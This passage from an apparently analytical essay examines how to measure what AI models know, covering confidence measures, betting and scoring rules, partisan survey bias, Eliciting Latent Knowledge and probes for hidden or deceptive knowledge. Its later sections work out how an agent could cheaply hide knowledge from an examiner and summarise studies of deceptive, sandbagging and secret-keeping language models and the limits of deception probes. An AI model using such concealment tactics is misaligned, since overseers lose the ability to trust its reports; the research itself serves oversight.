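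The tests covered GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the model's decisions contained information about illness that its stated probabilities lacked, though usually only a little. On average, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Some of this could come from rounding, since a model may give "30%" for several patients but decide slightly differently about them.

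Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were coherent. Suppose a model says that 30% of patients like this one have a certain symptom, and that the chance of disease is 50% with the symptom and 10% without it. Its overall probability should then be

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

If the model gives 0.3 instead, its probabilities are inconsistent. All the models made this kind of error, and those whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not always the most coherent. A model's overall probability can guide its decisions well even if it does not follow from the others it gives.

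Bets are harder to interpret when the model chooses the stakes. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), models predicted whether answers to mathematics and logic questions were correct. They started with a million imaginary coins and could stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for bets of less than 1,000.

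The size of the bet was therefore informative, but the small bets were too small to make sense as bets. With a 74% chance of winning at even odds, each coin staked gains 0.48 coins on average. Even a cautious bettor who values each doubling of her money equally would stake 48% of it, far more than the limit allowed. Either the models gave these predictions close to a 50% chance of being right, or they used the stake as another way to state their confidence. In the second case, stakes that agreed with stated confidence would not be an independent check on it.

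### Noise, or no single state?

When two measures disagree, one explanation is that at least one of them is a bad measure of a single credence. The students who saw the payment figures fit this explanation well, because they knew the right number and we can identify what drew them away from it. The other explanation is that the system has no single state to measure.

Kumaran and colleagues' results are consistent with the second explanation but don't establish it. They tested four models and found that token confidence and stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each measure still helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after they accounted for the other. Two inaccurate thermometers in the same room would show the same pattern. Each would improve a prediction of when people turn on the heating, because each corrects some of the other's errors.

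A single state could also produce the low correlation, but only if the measures were poor. Suppose the correlation is 0.35, both measures are equally good, and their errors are independent. Each measure then has a correlation of √0.35 ≈ 0.59 with the hidden credence, so the credence accounts for only 35% of the variation in either measure. An examiner who used one of them to decide whether a model's credence was above 40/41 would often be wrong.

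Kumaran and colleagues found more direct evidence inside a model. They changed the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with high or low confidence. The model declined 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, and only 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. So something inside the model works like confidence and affects what it does. But when they tried to predict both measures from the model's activity just before it answered, the activity contained largely separate information about each. They conclude that the model's internal confidence has more than one dimension, and that each measure captures only part of it.

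*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Miao and Ungar (2026) found two signals at right angles in a model's internal activity, one for how likely the model is to be right and one for the confidence it states. In principle, either could then change without the other, so it would be misleading to treat them as one credence plus random error.

This can be reconciled with Smolin and Wilder's success in using a single number. They tested newer, more capable models, and all 16 of their requests asked for a written response. They did not include token confidence, which depends on how likely the particular wording is as well as on the claim. A capable model's reports and decisions may well agree with each other even if its token probabilities measure something else.

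A model's credence can also change while it works out an answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability more than once after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A model that has followed one line of argument differs from a copy that has followed another, so this variation isn't noise in the usual sense.

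Suppose that seven out of ten attempts by a network conclude that a patient is ill, and each of those seven states a confidence of 0.95. Measuring confidence by repetition gives 0.7 instead. Both figures can be correct, because 0.7 describes what the network tends to conclude and 0.95 describes one copy after it has finished reasoning. If the patient is ill and the threshold for knowledge is 0.9, each of those seven copies would know it on the threshold view, but there may be no answer to whether the network knows it before it starts to reason.

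## Agents with a reason to hide what they know

The students who misreported the chance of a red urn had nothing to gain from looking ignorant. An agent that would gain from looking ignorant can give wrong answers, refuse good bets and state low probabilities. All three would then wrongly suggest that the agent doesn't know.

Flint objected to duck_master's proposal because a machine might answer falsely, and might also lose money on bets now to convince people that it was not very intelligent, so that it could turn against them later. He therefore wanted to look directly at a machine's internals without relying on its inputs and outputs, though he realised this might be impossible. duck_master replied that finding out whether a robot vacuum cleaner holds its knowledge in a usable form is essentially a matter of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

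### What a liar's answers reveal

Parikh points out that an agent who means to deceive still has to decide whether φ is true before giving the opposite answer. A listener who knows that the agent is lying can therefore take "φ is false" as a sign that the agent believes φ.

How much an observer learns from an agent's reply depends on how sure the observer is of her aim. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and she knows which. An observer who is sure she reverses her answers gets 1 bit from her reply, the same as from a reply known to be honest. If the observer thinks there is a 10% chance she is reversing them, the reply carries about 0.531 bits. At 50% it carries no information, because her unknown aim hides her belief just as the random bit hides the message in a one-time pad.

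A liar can also hide more by tossing a coin for each answer than by reversing every answer, because random replies carry no information even for an observer who knows her method. Many liars are less careful, and psychologists use this to test people they suspect of faking memory loss. They ask a long series of questions with two possible answers each. A person who remembers nothing should get about half right. The chance of getting 20 or fewer right out of 100 by guessing is less than one in a billion, so a score that low is strong evidence that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

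An agent's actions can also contradict its words. Parikh considers someone who doesn't want to get wet and says it is raining, but leaves her umbrella behind. She may be irrational or deceptive, or she may not know the language well. He thinks we have to decide which by the weight of the evidence.

### The cost of hiding in a bet

Bets are supposed to make dishonesty expensive, and for a proper scoring rule we can work out how expensive. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster with credence p who reports q expects a penalty of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). If we multiply the penalty by a stake of s dollars, reporting q instead of p costs her

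s(p − q)²

on average. With p = 0.95, q = 0.5 and s = $100, that is 100 × 0.45² = $20.25. If it is worth more than $20.25 to her that the examiner thinks she has no idea, she will report 0.5.

She may need only a smaller lie. If the examiner counts a credence of at least 0.9 as knowledge, she can report 0.89, which costs only 100 × 0.06² = $0.36. The examiner would have to raise the stake to $5,625 to make this lie cost $20.25.

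The long odds in the betting account give even less protection. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a claim and refuses a bet that risks $40 to win $1. She gives up

0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $40 = $0.59.

By contrast, someone who is only 50% sure and accepts the bet to look knowledgeable would lose $19.50 on average. Long odds discourage people from pretending to know things, but do little to stop them from hiding what they know, because even someone who is certain never wins much from such a bet.

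An examiner who is worried about concealment should offer a large prize for the right answer. Anyone who knows the answer then has to give up the prize to hide that knowledge. If there are many possible answers, few agents will win by guessing. But the prize has to be worth more to the agent than whatever it hopes to gain by seeming ignorant, and the examiner usually doesn't know how much that is.

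The motive for hiding also disappears if nobody can connect the bet to the bettor. An executive who denies that a merger is coming might still buy shares through an account she thinks is anonymous.

### Paying people to be accurate

Political scientists have tested whether small prizes change what people say about politically awkward facts. American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, the last year of the Republican Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a 1988 national survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved since 1980, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether people who give such answers have better information than they report.

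In 2004 and 2008, when the Republican George W. Bush was president, researchers asked representative samples of Americans five questions each about matters such as unemployment and the federal debt. They offered some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Without payment, 39.6% of answers were wrong in a way that flattered the person's own party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the figures were 34.8% and 28.7%, so the difference fell to 6.1 points. The size of this 5.4-point reduction is uncertain, because its standard error is 2.6 points.

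Money may not have been what reduced the paid group's bias. In 2008, another group received no payment, only an on-screen message saying it was really important to answer as accurately as possible. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the paid group and 9.9 for people who received neither. Mentioning President Bush in the questions seemed to weaken the effect of both treatments by about half, though this could have been chance.

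Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for saying "don't know", since a person who doesn't know the answer may pick the one that favours her party for lack of a better one. If a right answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 30 cents, someone who only wants money will answer when her confidence is above 0.3 and otherwise say "don't know". Small payments for right answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and people often recognised that they didn't know the answer. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap in factual beliefs might be more illusory than real.

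### What did the payments uncover?

Prior and colleagues allow that payment may have led these people to form new beliefs rather than admit what they already knew. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may reason that it must be high because a Republican is president. If payment makes accuracy matter more to her, she may notice that this is a poor way to work it out and think of better evidence.

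Some people give answers they probably don't believe. The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's crowd, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. Few political questions can be answered by looking at a photograph, so this method can't be used to measure how common such misreporting is.

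Later evidence suggests the effect is real but fairly small. Poliscidata's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* describes Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies covering 242 questions. On average, payments, appeals and similar methods reduced the difference between the parties from about 19% of the response scale to 14%. Payments had a larger effect than appeals, unlike in the 2008 experiment. Graham found little sign that the effect was greater among strong partisans or more educated people, although both explanations would lead us to expect it.

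Other researchers think most of the remaining difference is sincere. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) reports that the political scientist Erik Peterson and his colleagues found that payment reduced the gap only slightly. Payment also did not change which news sources people consulted, though someone who was only pretending to trust partisan news should have switched to a more reliable source when money was at stake. Dolan's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (2025) reports a study suggesting that disagreements about the economy after the 2024 election may have been sincere too.

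However, sincere belief doesn't explain all of the gap that remains after payment. Suppose a woman assigns a probability of 0.8 to an answer that embarrasses her party and 0.2 to one that flatters it. If a correct answer pays $2, the embarrassing one earns her (0.8 − 0.2) × $2 = $1.20 more on average. If supporting her party is worth $1.50 to her, she will still give the flattering answer. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the difference is only $0.20, and even weak loyalty will outweigh it.

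Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman make a different objection in *Expressive Survey Responding*, arguing that people often use interchangeable factual claims to justify political loyalties that hardly change. If a claim would lose them money in an experiment, people may drop it without changing how they vote. On the answering account, a voter who gives the right unemployment figure for $2 may well know it. But if she ignores that figure when she makes political decisions, her paid answer is a poor guide to what she relies on.

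### Questions that people cannot check

Rewarding correct answers also requires an examiner who has the answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to find out what a machine knows when people can't check its answers.

In one example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault. It contains a predictor that works out what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft in detail, because the theft affects what happens next, but a person who watches the predicted video sees only a diamond.

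The obvious remedy is to train another program, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the right answers for cases they understand and correct the reporter until it matched them. At least two kinds of reporter would then get perfect marks:

- A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds.
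- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and says that.

These two reporters give different answers only when people are wrong about the diamond, and in those cases the people supplying the training answers would mark the human simulator right. So more examples of the same kind don't help. Christiano and colleagues considered adding a preference for simpler reporters, but the machine might represent the world in such an unfamiliar way that imitating a person would be simpler than translating. They went through a series of such proposals and described a possible failure for each.

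The human simulator tells people what they would have believed anyway because its training rewarded that. It could therefore badly mislead an examiner without any motive to hide anything, so the problem is wider than the one that worried Flint.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the difference between what language models state and what researchers can read from their internal activity. They began by defining knowledge as a ranking. Take a question and a list of plausible answers, some right and some wrong, and use the model to give each answer a score. The model's degree of knowledge, by that method of scoring, is

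K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

If K is 1, the model has full knowledge of the answer to that question. In principle, we should average K over every wording of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question.

The scores can come from outside or inside the model. External scores use the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, either when it produces the answer or when it replies "True" to a question about whether the answer is correct. For an internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple program that estimates the probability that an answer is right from the numbers inside the network as it processes the question and answer.

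One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
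| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the probability of producing it ranks three pairs correctly, so K = 3/8. Scoring by the probability of "True" gives 5/8, since "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie. Scoring with the probe gives 8/8.

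Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe found more knowledge than any of the external scores. The difference averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

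Full knowledge in this sense is a weak condition. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, and nobody with that credence should bet on it at even odds, let alone at 40 to 1. Under the ranking definition, the best guess counts as known, much as it counts as believed in Jovićević's model. On the threshold view, the same score would mean that Gemma doesn't know who makes the bus.

It is also uncertain how much of the knowledge was hidden. Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score does better than every possible external score, but they tested only three external scores. They trained the probe on labelled examples, but not the external scores, so a better external method might close some of the gap. However, the probe couldn't simply have learned the answers to the test questions, because they kept those facts out of its training.

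Even if the information is in the network, the model may not use it. The experiment shows that a probe can pick out the right answer, but not that any part of Gemma does. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the information is usable by the probe but may not be usable by the model.

### Reading a system that is misleading people

These models had no reason to hide who makes a bus, so the results don't show whether a probe would work on a model that deceives. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues came closer to testing this by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. Probes could often still recover the right answer. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which shows how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between contexts where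 the model was truthful and contexts where it wasn't, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

Another approach is to look for the deception itself. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their probe separated honest from deceptive responses by Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, in situations that included hiding insider trading and deliberately answering below its ability. Set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

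For yes-or-no questions, a reliable lie detector would supply what Parikh's observer lacks, since anyone who knows that an answer is a lie can reverse it. But a probe that catches 97% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers isn't reliable enough if lies are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, then out of 100,000 answers the probe will flag 97 lies and 999 honest answers, so only about 9% of the flagged answers are lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that their probes did not yet perform well enough for a robust defence.

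### Do internal methods replace answers?

To train their probe, Gekhman and colleagues needed questions where the model had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. They mostly chose questions the model had already answered correctly. So they used the answering account to decide what the model knew in the easy cases, then used the probe where the model's answers were wrong.

This is a reasonable way to build an instrument. Early thermometer makers marked the points where ice melts and water boils, then trusted the scale in between. Answers can help calibrate internal methods in a similar way, and an examiner who has trained a probe no longer has to believe the system's answers. That gives Flint part of what he wanted, though he would still need the machine's inputs and outputs at the start.

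The weakness of a probe trained only on honest answers is that it may miss facts the network conceals, because the network might represent a fact in one form when it states it and in another when it conceals it. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of coherence and use offer some further checks on what the probe detects.

Researchers can test the step directly by planting the secret themselves. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), training models to use a piece of information, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it when asked directly. The researchers could often uncover the secret by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue. This was among the most effective methods, some of which, like this one, didn't require examining the model's internals.

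The models knew their secrets on any reasonable version of the answering account, because a suitable prompt made them reveal the secrets. But Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models to deny the secrets when asked directly, and a prompt that avoids this trained habit might not work on a system with its own reasons for hiding what it knows.
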